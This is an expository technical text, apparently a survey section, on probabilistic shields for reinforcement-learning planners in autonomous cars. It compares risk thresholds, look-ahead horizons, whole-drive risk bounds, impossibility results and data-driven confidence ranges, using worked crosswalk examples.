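At the crosswalk, the avoidance probabilities are 0.9999 for "slow down" and 0.99 for "keep speed". With λ = 0.995, an action needs an avoidance probability of at least 0.995 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.9949, so the shield blocks "keep speed". With λ = 0.98, the minimum falls to about 0.9799, and the shield allows it. The shield blocks "keep speed" when λ is above about 0.9901.

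Rearranging the test shows how much risk it tolerates:

r(a) ≤ V_min + (1 − λ) · (1 − V_min)

The shield allows up to 1 − λ of additional risk, and somewhat less when the situation is already dangerous. With a λ of 0.995, it allows an action with a collision risk of 0.005, fifty times the risk of slowing down. To limit the additional risk to one in a million, λ has to be 0.999999. Even then, the limit applies to each action separately and does not cap the risk of a whole drive.

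Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi, for which they call a 0.5% limit on the probability of a collision with other cars "sensible". They presumably mean it as an illustration. If the limit applied to each trip and the taxi reached it, one trip in 200 would end in a collision.

### Absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold sets the same limit in every state. With a required avoidance probability of 0.995, the shield allows "slow down" at the crosswalk and blocks "keep speed", just as it does with λ = 0.995. The two thresholds give different results once the pedestrian has stepped out in front of a car at full speed, because braking then avoids a collision only half the time and no action reaches 0.995. Cano Córdoba's remedy is to take the safest action in such states, which here is braking.

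An absolute threshold is at least as strict as a relative one set to the same number. In Cano Córdoba's example, the threshold is 0.6 and the safest action has an avoidance probability of 0.75. The absolute rule blocks every action below 0.6, while the relative rule allows actions down to 0.45 (0.6 × 0.75). An absolute threshold is also easier to explain to an assessor, as long as the safety case states how often the car will be in a state where no action meets it.

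*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, considers a stricter rule that assumes the worst possible driving after the current action instead of the best. At the crosswalk, that means a car that never brakes for the pedestrian, so the risks become 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for "keep speed" and 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for "slow down". With a limit of 0.005, neither action passes. Any action that passes keeps the risk within the limit regardless of later choices, but the rule ignores that the shield itself would brake later. Jansen and colleagues warn that the rule can leave the system with no allowed action.

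### Comparing violation probabilities

The formal definition in the 2018 version compares the probabilities of breaking the specification, not of keeping it. An action passes if

δ · r(a) ≤ V_min

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield tolerates up to twice the lowest achievable risk. This suits rare events better than the avoidance form, because the designer can write "at most twice the risk" without a long row of nines. "Keep speed" has a hundred times the risk of "slow down", so it passes only if δ is 0.01 or less.

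The ratio stops being useful when some action carries no risk. Suppose the car could also stop well before the crosswalk, with zero probability of a collision in the model. V_min is then 0, so no action with any risk can pass for any positive δ. The shield becomes a classical one and blocks even slowing down, which has a risk of 0.0001. Heck and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where a completely safe strategy always existed and the shield permitted no risky choice for any δ they tried.

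At the other extreme, the ratio is far too lenient. With the pedestrian in the road and the car at full speed, braking carries a risk of 0.5 and not braking a risk of 0.9. Since 0.9 is less than twice 0.5, a shield with δ = 0.5 lets the car drive on.

The rules give these verdicts in the two situations:

| Rule | An action passes if | Pedestrian at kerb | Pedestrian out, car at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
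| Classical | it carries no risk | nothing passes | nothing passes |
| Relative, λ = 0.995 | 1 − r(a) ≥ 0.995 · (1 − V_min) | slow down | brake |
| Relative, λ = 0.98 | 1 − r(a) ≥ 0.98 · (1 − V_min) | slow down, keep speed | brake |
| Absolute, 0.995 | 1 − r(a) ≥ 0.995 | slow down | nothing passes |
| Ratio, δ = 0.5 | 0.5 · r(a) ≤ V_min | slow down | brake, do not brake |

The avoidance form seems the better choice for a car, but its threshold is hard to set. When V_min is 0, this form caps the added risk at 1 − λ. Heck and colleagues tested a shield with a fixed cap on added risk, and in many of their models it behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield.

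The two relative forms are also easy to confuse. In Cano Córdoba's example, λ = ½ and the safest strategy fails 10% of the time. He writes that an action with a 20% chance of avoiding the unsafe states would pass, but his formula requires 45%. The example fits the ratio form if the 20% is instead the chance of a violation. An assessor who reads "threshold 0.5" in a safety case should therefore ask which formula it refers to.

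Some shields change the threshold during operation. Jansen and colleagues suggest weakening it in small steps when the system stops making progress, and restoring it afterwards. This is a sensible way to get unstuck in a video game, but a car stuck at a busy crosswalk would gradually accept more risk to pedestrians because it was delayed. Once λ fell from 0.995 to 0.99, the shield would allow the car to keep its speed. A safety case for such a shield has to use the lowest value that λ can reach.

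### How far to look ahead

All these tests need to calculate the violation probability over a limited time. A car that slows at every occupied crosswalk, but still has a 0.0001 probability of a collision at each one, has a 63% chance of at least one collision over 10,000 such crosswalks. Over unlimited driving, the probability approaches 1 for every action. The relative tests then allow every action, because each is as risky as the safest one. An absolute threshold blocks them all.

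Designers therefore compute the risk over a finite horizon. Könighofer and colleagues mention the length of a mission or the duration of a safety procedure as possible choices. Another reason to keep the horizon short, according to Jansen and colleagues, is that errors in the traffic model accumulate with every step.

A shield with a one-step horizon missed the danger at the crosswalk, and longer horizons can fail too. Jansen and colleagues used a ten-step horizon in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts in a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded learner won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% without a shield. It won 7% in a larger maze with three ghosts and none in the largest maze, which had four. The ghosts could encircle the player, and looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being trapped.

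The same thing can happen on a road. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 25 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 52 m and just over four seconds to stop. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, a ten-step horizon covers one second, and the car cannot reach a queue 60 m away in that time. The shield therefore computes zero risk for "keep speed" until the gap is about 23 m, by which point a collision is certain.

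The horizon should therefore be at least as long as the car takes to stop, which is 42 steps here. Alternatively, the designer can mark as bad every state from which the car can no longer stop in time, so that a short horizon is enough. This works well for a stationary queue but is harder for people who may or may not move into the car's path.

Longer horizons take more computing time because there are more situations to analyse. A pedestrian who can move by up to one cell in each direction per step could be in any of 441 cells after ten steps and any of 7,225 after 42. For two pedestrians, the number of combinations grows from about 194,000 to about 52 million.

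### Computing the risks in advance or on the road

The 2018 shield computes its risks before the system runs and stores them in a table, so the designer can later change the threshold without recalculating them. For the largest Pac-Man maze, the calculation took roughly 270,000 model-checking runs and about six hours on one processor core.

Using such a table is quick. In Heck and colleagues' tests, ratio-type shields handled between 2,200 and 3,000 decisions per second on a single core, including the simulation. That is less than half a millisecond per decision, while a planner that decides ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each. But the largest model tested had only about 87,000 states, and each table is valid only for the layout it describes. A car would need a separate table for every junction on its route, and a new one whenever roadworks moved a lane.

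An online shield, like the one that Könighofer and colleagues tested on the game Snake, doesn't need such a table because it computes the risks between one decision and the next. This lets it handle surroundings that nobody analysed beforehand. But other agents keep moving while it computes, so it has to analyse every position they could have reached by the next decision.

Heck and colleagues computed V_min in less than a second for each of their models, but that may still be too slow for a planner that decides ten times a second. If the result comes late, the shield cannot make its comparison, so the designer must decide in advance whether the car then brakes or follows the planner.

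Analysing each road user separately keeps the models small, but the threshold then limits the total risk only if the separate risks are combined first. Jansen and colleagues combine them before applying the threshold. If an action has an independent risk of 0.01 for each of two pedestrians, the combined risk is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199. Cano Córdoba's parking-lot shields apply the threshold to each pedestrian separately. With λ = 0.995, an action could carry a risk of 0.005 for each of ten people and still pass. If those risks are independent, the probability of hitting at least one person is about 4.9%, almost ten times the 0.5% allowed for each person.

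## Whether a shield bounds the risk of a whole drive

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. Even with λ at 0.999999, if every decision adds the full one-in-a-million risk the shield allows, the extra risk of a violation over the hour is about 3.5%. This can happen even if the shield applies its rule correctly every time.

Crosswalks add up in the same way. If a car passes *n* crosswalks with an independent collision risk *r* at each, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 100 crosswalks:

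- At full speed, with *r* = 0.01, it is about 0.63.
- After slowing down, with *r* = 0.0001, it is about 0.01.

A shield with λ = 0.98 therefore permits the total risk of 0.63, and one with λ = 0.995 lowers it to 0.01. But λ alone does not set the total, which also depends on the number of crosswalks. On a route with 1,000 crosswalks, the shield with λ = 0.995 permits a total of about 0.095. If the risks are not independent, the exact total changes, but it can never exceed *n* × *r*.

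A safety case would more naturally start with a total risk bound ν, a limit on the probability that the car breaks the safety specification at least once during the drive. The shield's designer then has to show that the bound holds whatever the planner proposes.

### An allowed action that ends in a certain collision

Cano Córdoba shows how far a per-action threshold can be from such a bound. His example is abstract, but it fits a car stuck behind a parked lorry on a narrow road. The car can edge out to look for a gap, with a 10% risk that an oncoming vehicle hits it. If it isn't hit, it returns to exactly where it started. Or it can wait for the lorry to leave, with a 1% risk that another vehicle hits it from behind, and then drive on safely.

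Waiting is the safest action, with an avoidance probability of 0.99. If the car edges out once and then waits, it avoids a collision with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. With a relative threshold of λ = 0.9, the shield allows any action with at least 0.9 times the avoidance probability of the safest action. That minimum is also 0.891, so the car may edge out. Once the car pulls back in, the situation is the same as before, and the shield allows it to edge out again. The probability of a collision is 65% after ten attempts and 99% after 44. Because the shield never intervenes, a planner that always edges out is certain to crash eventually.

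The error comes from the assumption behind *r*(*a*) that the car will drive as safely as possible after the current action. Each time, the shield computes the risk of edging out once more and then waiting, but the car never waits. The total risk depends on how often the planner edges out, which the calculation does not include. By Cano Córdoba's formula, the total risk is 10% for a planner that edges out half the time and 91% for one that does so 99% of the time.

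An absolute threshold of 0.9 would block this action, whose avoidance probability is 0.891. If edging out carried a risk of 8% instead of 10%, its avoidance probability would be about 0.911. The shield would then allow it, and a planner that kept repeating it would still crash eventually.

Cano Córdoba also proves that the relative shield is "minimally correct", meaning that it enforces its specification and interferes no more than any other correct shield. The specification requires only that each action pass the λ test, so the theorem can hold even when a crash is certain. He points out that a bound on the total risk needs a different kind of specification, because it is not a property of individual drives. A recording of a drive can show that an action failed the λ test, but not that the probability of a collision, over all the drives that might have happened, was above ν.

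### Dividing the bound among the steps

The simplest repair is to give each step a share of the total. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train a second "backup" policy whose only aim is to avoid violations. The planner's action passes only if the violation probability, with the backup policy in control from the next step on, is below that step's limit. For a drive of *T* steps, each limit can be ν/*T*. Whatever the planner proposes, its actions together then add at most ν. (Any risk that the backup policy runs before the first of the planner's actions passes comes on top, so the designer should leave room for it.)

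This works well where the agent can nearly always get back to a state with almost no risk, but it works badly on a road with crosswalks. With ν = 0.01 and 36,000 decisions, the limit for each decision is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. The violation probability covers the rest of the drive, including every crosswalk still ahead, and even the safest driving carries a risk of 0.0001 at each crosswalk, which is far above the limit. The shield therefore rejects every action the planner proposes until the car has passed the last crosswalk, and the backup policy drives instead.

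If the length of the drive is not known in advance, the limits must have a finite sum, as with ν/2, ν/4, ν/8 and so on. They soon become so small that the shield allows almost no risk.

### Why a safe shield must block some safe planners

A cleverer shield could keep track of how much risk the planner has already taken and spend the rest of the bound where it is useful. Heck and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how well any such scheme can work. They define two properties that one would like a shield to have:

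- **Strong safety:** whatever the planner, the planner and shield together have a violation probability of at most ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a planner on its own already has a violation probability of at most ν, the shield never changes its actions.

The classical shield has both properties when ν = 0, but for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, in some models no shield has both.

The proof needs only five states. In road terms, a diversion sends the car down the left or the right road with equal probability. On either road the car can stop, which is safe, or go, which leads to a certain collision. The five states are the fork, the two roads, "collision" and "arrived safely". Let ν be 0.5. There are four simple planners:

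| Left road | Right road | Violation probability | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| go | stop | 0.5 | yes |
| stop | go | 0.5 | yes |
| go | go | 1 | no |

Suppose the car is on the left road and the planner selects "go". If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the planner in the second row, which is within the bound, so the shield is not strongly permissive. If the shield allows it, it must block "go" on the right road, because otherwise the planner in the last row has a violation probability of 1. But blocking "go" on the right road interferes with the planner in the third row. Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties.

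The violation probability depends on what the planner would do on both roads, but the shield receives the planner's choice on only one of them. No amount of computing power can make up for this missing information.

The argument also holds for smaller risks. Suppose each of the two roads comes up on 1% of drives and the other 98% are harmless. "Go" on one road then gives a total risk of 0.01 and "go" on both gives 0.02, so the same contradiction arises for ν = 0.01. The theorem does not prove that every model has this problem, but a designer should expect it because real traffic branches at every step.

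### Keeping a running tally

Heck and colleagues construct two shields that each keep one of the strong properties and weaken the other. Both keep a running tally along the current drive, but they make different assumptions about the branches the drive did not take.

The *optimistic* shield assumes the safest possible driving on those branches. Its tally is the incurred risk, the sum over all decisions so far of

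Pr(path so far) × (*r*(*a*) − V_min(*s*))

The bracket is the extra risk of the chosen action over the safest one. The factor in front is the probability that the drive would unfold exactly as it has up to that decision. The shield allows an action as long as the tally stays at or below ν − V_min(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Once the tally reaches that limit, the shield allows only the safest actions.

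On the drive with 100 crosswalks and ν = 0.02, even the safest driving accounts for 0.00995 of the limit, which leaves 0.01005. Keeping speed at the first crosswalk adds about 0.0098, so the shield allows it. Doing so again at the second would add 0.0096 and exceed the limit, so the car has to slow down there and at every later crosswalk for as long as nobody steps out.

The tally undercounts risk on unlikely branches. For example, a planner might slow down at each crosswalk until a pedestrian steps out for the first time. It brakes for that pedestrian and any later one, but from then on it approaches every crosswalk at full speed. The probability that somebody steps out at the first crosswalk is only 0.02, so on such a drive the tally counts each later risk at a fiftieth of its size or less. The tally never reaches 0.01005, so the shield blocks nothing, and the planner's total violation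 probability is about 0.40, twenty times the bound. Strong safety has to cover every planner, including those with odd behavior that nobody has found, even if no engineer would design one like this on purpose.

The optimistic shield has strong permissiveness, meaning that it never overrides a planner that is within the bound. Its safety guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that *some* planner within the bound could have made the same choices on this particular drive.

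The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous possible driving on the other branches. It starts by allowing only the safest actions and keeps a tally of how much safer the car has been than the worst driver in the model. Once this incurred safety reaches V_max(*s*₀) − ν, where V_max is the highest violation probability that any way of driving can produce, the shield allows riskier actions. This shield is strongly safe. It is permissive in a weak sense, because it interferes only while the choices so far could also have come from a planner that breaks the bound.

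On the same drive, the worst driver never slows or brakes, and hits somebody with probability 0.84. The tally therefore has to reach 0.82 before the shield relaxes. If a car slows at all 100 crosswalks and nobody steps out, its tally reaches only 0.18, so the shield never lets it keep its speed at a crosswalk.

### Building a safe shield from recorded drives

Some shields between these extremes are strongly safe and cannot allow any further planner without breaking the bound. Heck and colleagues call them *saturated*. At the fork, one saturated shield allows "go" only on the left road, and another only on the right. Mixed versions allow "go" on the left with probability at most *p* and on the right with probability at most 1 − *p*. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every model and every ν, but the general proof does not give a way to compute one.

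They approach it step by step instead, using a log of what the planner has done:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of a history and the choice the planner made after it.
3. Compute the highest violation probability that any planner could reach if the shield also allowed this choice.
4. If the result is at most ν, add the choice to the shield. Otherwise discard it.

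At the fork, if "go" on the left road comes first in the log, the worst-case risk is 0.5 and the shield allows that action. Allowing "go" on the right road as well would raise the worst-case risk to 1, so the shield leaves it out. Every intermediate shield is safe, and with more data the shield gets closer to a saturated one.

The outcome depends on the order of the log. Heck and colleagues warn that adding unimportant choices early can leave no room for useful ones later. On a road, who bears the risk would also depend on that order. The shield would expose people on the left road to a danger it protects people on the right road from, only because the left road came first in the log. A safety case would need a better justification for treating them differently, and the bound ν does not provide one.

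The same procedure can run while the agent operates. The shield starts with no data, and after each episode (one complete run of the task) it expands the set of allowed choices as far as it safely can. It therefore blocks a risky choice the first time but may allow it from the next episode on.

Waiting until the end of the episode to update the shield matters. Suppose the shield updated at every decision instead. If the car took the left road and the planner selected "go", the shield would check that adding this choice is safe and allow it. If the car took the right road, the shield would start from the same initial version, make the same check for "go" there, and allow that too. Each version of the shield is safe, but a planner that selects "go" on both roads is never blocked, and its violation probability is 1. A software team could easily make this mistake, because checking the shield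 after every update would not reveal it.

### Planners that declare their risk in advance

The impossibility theorem concerns shields that receive the history and the planner's current choice, and nothing else. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around it by requiring more from the planner. Their agent carries a "safety level", which is the violation probability it may still use up, and it starts at the total bound. With every action, the agent also declares what its level will be in each possible next state. The shield checks two conditions:

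- The average of the declared levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no higher than the current level.
- No declared level is lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

At the fork, the planner starts with a level of 0.5. If it declares 1 for the left road and 0 for the right, which average to 0.5, it may go on the left road but must stop on the right. To go on both, it would have to declare 1 for each, and the shield would reject that. The shield can admit every planner within the bound and no others. The theorem still holds, because the declaration supplies the information that was missing, which is a commitment about the road not taken.

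The guarantee holds even if the planner declares a poor split of its risk level. A planner that assigns too much of that level to an empty road has to drive very cautiously afterwards. It cannot change the split later, because the shield enforces the declared levels.

The shield no longer works with just any existing planner, because the planner has to output a set of levels along with each action and needs training inside the shield to use them well. A manufacturer that buys a finished planner would have to go back to its supplier for these changes. In simulated tasks, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that the shielded agents stayed within bounds of 0.001 to 0.05 throughout training. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. Learning was usually slightly slower than without a shield, and much slower in two tasks where the direct route was too dangerous.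 They also remark that the per-action probabilistic shield of 2020 may violate safety in practice, which agrees with Cano Córdoba's example.

Later work does not require the designer to know the model exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of "violation budget" with ranges of probabilities estimated from data. *ProSh* (2025) needs no known model and gives each state a budget for the expected *discounted* cost. Discounting makes later events count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one. Discounting is common in reinforcement learning, but an assessor would have to convert the bound on discounted collisions into a bound on undiscounted ones.

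### Results on four small models

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models: a corridor with slippery cells (15 states), a power-management problem (797 states), and two drone-delivery tasks (1,859 and about 87,000 states). None is a driving task, and the shield always used the exact model. They ran three agents on each model, one trained only for reward, one trained to be cautious, and one that acted at random. They tried three values of ν for each combination, from 0.05 to 0.2 in the corridor and from 0.01 to 0.2 in the other models.

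The power-management task is the clearest example of risk accumulating across actions. The agent serves incoming requests and has to avoid running out of battery too early. Without a shield, the reward-driven agent failed with probability 0.479, almost 48 times the bound of 0.01. A shield with a fixed cap on the added risk of each action left this probability unchanged, because no single action added enough risk for the shield to block it. With a shield built from logs, the probability was 0.010.

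The table compares this case with that of a cautious agent in the smaller drone task, whose own violation probability of 0.014 was already far below the bound of 0.2. The memoryless shield is a variant, built from logs, that decides by the current state alone.

| Shield | Power management, reward-driven agent, ν = 0.01: violation probability | Actions allowed | Drone delivery, cautious agent, ν = 0.2: violation probability | Actions allowed |
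|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.000 | 77.1% | 0.000 | 55.4% |
| Fixed cap per action | 0.479 | about 100% | 0.014 | about 100% |
| Built from logs | 0.010 | 79.2% | 0.011 | 85.5% |
| Built between episodes | 0.010 | 79.0% | 0.009 | 81.0% |
| Memoryless | 0.009 | 79.4% | 0.001 | 64.0% |

In the drone task, the cautious agent needed no shield, but the shield built from logs still blocked about one in seven of the agent's actions. Such interference is the theorem's practical drawback, because a shield that is safe for every planner has to interfere with some planners that were already safe.

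In the power-management task, the share of actions allowed by the constructed shield was only two percentage points higher than the share allowed by the classical one. Small gains are typical of strict bounds. At ν = 0.01, the shield built from logs gained less than five points over the classical shield in eight of the nine combinations of model and agent. The exception was the cautious agent in the smaller drone task, where the share of allowed actions rose from 55% to 83%. The gains were larger at ν = 0.2. For the reward-driven agent in the larger drone task, the share rose from 16% to 74%. A bound for a car would have to be far below 0.01, so a constructed shield would probably permit little beyond the safest actions.

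The optimistic shield let through almost everything the random agent did in the corridor. With a bound of 0.05, the violation probability was 0.73, the same as without a shield. The pessimistic shield allowed about as much as the classical shield in all four models.

On one processor core, the shields built from logs handled 1,600 to 2,300 decisions per second, and those that grew between episodes handled 700 to 1,800. A planner that makes ten decisions per second would be well within these limits. These shields needed 40 to 432 MB of additional memory, compared with at most about 14 MB for the simpler shields.

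But the episodes in these tests lasted 50 steps, which is five seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. The shield that grows between episodes slows down in proportion to episode length, because its histories get longer. With 200 steps, it was down to about 300 decisions per second in the smaller drone task. If that trend continued to the 36,000 steps of an hour's drive, which is a rough extrapolation, a single decision would take about 0.6 seconds, six times as long as the planner can wait. A constructed shield also allows a risky choice only after a history that it has on record, and no two hours of traffic are alike. The memoryless shield avoids both problems, but in the largest model it allowed the reward-driven agent no more than the classical shield did at any of the three bounds.

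## Guarantees when the traffic model is estimated from data

Heck and colleagues gave their shields the exact model of each task, but nobody has an exact model of a real crosswalk. The 0.02 probability that a pedestrian steps out would probably come from people counting pedestrians in recordings. If 200 of 10,000 stepped out, the estimate would be 0.02, but a different 10,000 would have given a slightly different figure. A shield built as if the estimate were exact may allow more risk than its designer intended.

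A guarantee based on sampled data involves two probabilities: with confidence 1 − α over the data, the violation probability is at most ν.

### Confidence and probability

At most a share ν of the shielded car's possible drives violate the safety specification. The confidence level describes how reliably the data collection produces a true bound. If 100 teams each recorded their own 10,000 pedestrians and built a shield with α = 0.01, on average no more than one team would get a false bound. That team could not tell that its bound was false, and its true violation probability could be slightly or far above ν.

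In a fleet, violations within ν are scattered over many drives, but an unlucky data set affects every car because they all use the same traffic model.

Suppose a manufacturer claims ν = 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence, so α = 0.01. Before anyone collects the data, the chance that a given drive will break the specification is at most α + ν, or just over 0.01. Nearly all of this bound comes from α, so the 10⁻⁶ figure alone leaves out most of the uncertainty.

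### From counts to ranges

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn counts into ranges with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. If the recordings contain a given state and action *n* times, the true probability of a transition lies, with confidence 1 − α, within

± √( ln(2/α) / (2*n*) )

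of the estimate. With *n* = 10,000 and α = 0.01, this half-width is about 0.016. The pedestrian's 0.02 could then be as high as 0.036, and the risk of keeping speed could be 0.018 instead of 0.01.

In this formula, raising the confidence level requires far less additional data than narrowing the range. With the same sample, lowering α from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ only widens the range from ±0.016 to ±0.031. Narrowing the range to ±0.001 at α = 0.01 takes about 2.6 million pedestrians.

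It helps that the ranges widen slowly as confidence increases, because a traffic model contains many probabilities and all of them have to be within their ranges at once. Galesloot and colleagues divide α equally among the transitions, since the chance that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. In a model with a million transitions and α = 0.01, each transition gets 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to the ±0.031 range above.

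The amount of data required is a bigger problem, because each combination of state and action needs its own 10,000 observations. With only two actions per state, the junction model with two cars and about 1.15 million states would need about 23 billion observations. Engineers would have to pool states, for instance by assuming that pedestrians behave alike at all crosswalks of a certain type, and the confidence level does not account for the possibility that such an assumption is wrong.

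Hoeffding's inequality also gives wider intervals than necessary for rare events, because it doesn't account for how little the count varies when the probability is close to zero. In their work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from the exact distribution of the count. For 200 out of 10,000 and α = 0.01, the interval is about 0.017 to 0.024, so the risk of keeping speed is at most 0.012. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter methods may exist and chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

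When the count is zero, the calculation is the one that gave 30,000 collision-free crosswalk encounters. For an event with probability ε, the chance (1 − ε)ⁿ of never seeing it is at most e^(−ε*n*), which falls to α once

*n* ≥ ln(1/α) / ε

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 10 m/s². To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergency stops exceed this limit, an engineer needs about 4,600 recorded emergency stops, all within the limit. Using Hoeffding's inequality on the same recordings, the engineer could only rule out rates above 24 in 1,000.

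### Planning against the worst value in each range

An interval MDP is an MDP in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The lowest achievable violation probability then becomes

V(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [ max over allowed P of Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · V(*s*′) ]

The car picks the action, and an imaginary adversary then picks the least favourable probabilities that the ranges allow. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the adversary cannot simply set the probability of every bad outcome to its upper limit.

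Suppose the recordings distinguish between pedestrians who walk out and pedestrians who run out, and the car keeps its speed:

| What the pedestrian does | Estimate | Range (±0.016) | Collision risk | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the kerb | 0.980 | 0.964 to 0.996 | 0 | 0.964 |
| Walks out | 0.015 | 0 to 0.031 | 0.4 | 0.015 |
| Runs out | 0.005 | 0 to 0.021 | 0.8 | 0.021 |

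To find the worst case, a program first assigns every outcome its lower limit, for a total probability of 0.964. It then assigns the remaining 0.036, starting with the most dangerous outcome. Running out is assigned its upper limit of 0.021, and walking out is assigned the other 0.015. The risk is 0.021 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.4 ≈ 0.023, compared with 0.01 for the estimates. Using both upper limits would give a risk of 0.029, but the probabilities would add up to 1.016.

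The bound is conservative because the adversary may choose a different probability at every step, whereas the true probability is unknown but fixed.

Uncertainty can also distort the comparison between actions. The 0.5% chance of a collision after slowing down is also an estimate, and if it comes from 10,000 observations, the true value could be as high as 2.1%. The worst-case risk is then about 0.08% for slowing down, almost eight times the original figure, and about 1.9% for keeping speed. Keeping speed now appears about 24 times as risky as slowing down, rather than a hundred times.

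### Shields built from recorded data

Galesloot and colleagues designed their shield for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed log without trying actions itself. This suits driving, where trial and error could kill someone. The log comes from an existing "baseline" policy, which for a car might be the behavior of a group of human drivers. They use the log to build an interval MDP, compute the worst-case risk of every action, and remove each action whose risk is at least a threshold θ. The program then searches for a policy that improves on the baseline using only the remaining actions.

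They prove that, with confidence 1 − α, every action the shield allows has a true risk of at most θ, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. To keep the computation manageable, they ignore the risk already taken, so the limit applies to each action, not to a whole drive. The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does provide the two-layer statement with ν. It checks declared risk levels, as in their earlier work, but averages them using the least favourable probabilities in the ranges.

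Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four small tasks, with 90% confidence. The threshold was 0.2 in three tasks and 0.01 in the largest, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. With small logs, the shielded versions of two learning methods generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more on average than all the unshielded runs did, at every log size. The evidence on safety is less direct. Unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes reach one, though a policy with a positive average may too.

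In some tasks the shielded baseline became worse as the log grew, because more data narrowed the ranges and let more actions pass the fixed threshold θ. A manufacturer that adds data without changing θ can expect its car to take more risk, though still within θ.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their shield, which uses ranges, with one that treats the estimates as exact. They tested both on three tasks, each in two variants, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With small and moderate samples, the second shield often fell short of the required safety level. The range-based shield met it, but in one Pac-Man variant the ranges from small samples were so wide that no valid shield existed. The check was coarse, with 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds. By the zero-violation formula, even 45 episodes without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that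 the violation probability is below about 7%.

### Collecting data while the shield is running

A log may contain little data on actions that the baseline rarely took. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore update the shield while the agent learns. At first there is no data, and typically no action meets the default threshold of a 5% risk over the next 100 steps. When no action meets it, the shield allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Every 1,000 episodes, it recomputes the ranges and the list of allowed actions.

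A cautious shield can get stuck this way because it blocks the actions whose safety the agent needs to test. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent pick a random action in 5% of steps, including actions the shield forbids. This helped in two of the five simulated tasks, where the agent otherwise never found the better routes. A car that makes ten decisions a second would take an unchecked random action every two seconds on average, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator.

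In a task called "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. The final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. In another task, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced the failure rate from 99.2% to about 4%, roughly what a shield with the exact model achieved.

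The shield did worse in an aircraft task where another plane changes altitude at random. The final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold, and the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule. The shield's success at the crossroads also depended on a long horizon. With 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and failed as often as it did without a shield.

These results have no confidence level. The default method starts from guessed ranges and adjusts them as counts come in, and it has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Brorholt and colleagues also tested a version with Hoeffding ranges, which has such a guarantee, but it needed more data and sometimes never became precise enough to be useful.

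### Shields without a full traffic model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that uses a short logic program instead of transition probabilities. A neural network estimates the probabilities of facts from sensor data, such as a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead. An engineer supplies rules, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle leads to a crash with probability 0.9". Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the planner's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

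Yang and colleagues prove that this correction never makes a planner less safe, as measured by the program. But when the danger is rare, it barely makes the planner safer. Suppose a planner keeps its speed at the crosswalk 90% of the time and slows down otherwise, and the program correctly assigns these actions safety values of 0.99 and 0.9999. After the correction, the planner still keeps its speed 89.9% of the time, and the collision risk falls from 0.00901 to 0.00900. If the planner always keeps its speed, the correction changes nothing, because the probability of slowing down is zero and stays zero when multiplied.

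The program also normally looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a collision that is two steps away. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend it to options, which are whole manoeuvres such as driving to the next intersection. A neural network called a critic learns the probability that an option will finish safely. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

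(safety of this step) × (1 if the option ends here, otherwise the estimated safety of the rest)

The method needs only observed steps and the one-step safety values from the logic program. Ascari and colleagues tested the shield in a simulated grid town where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move instead of making the one it selected. Compared with the one-step logic shield, a critic trained in advance reduced violations by 98%, and a critic that learned along the way reduced them by 75%.

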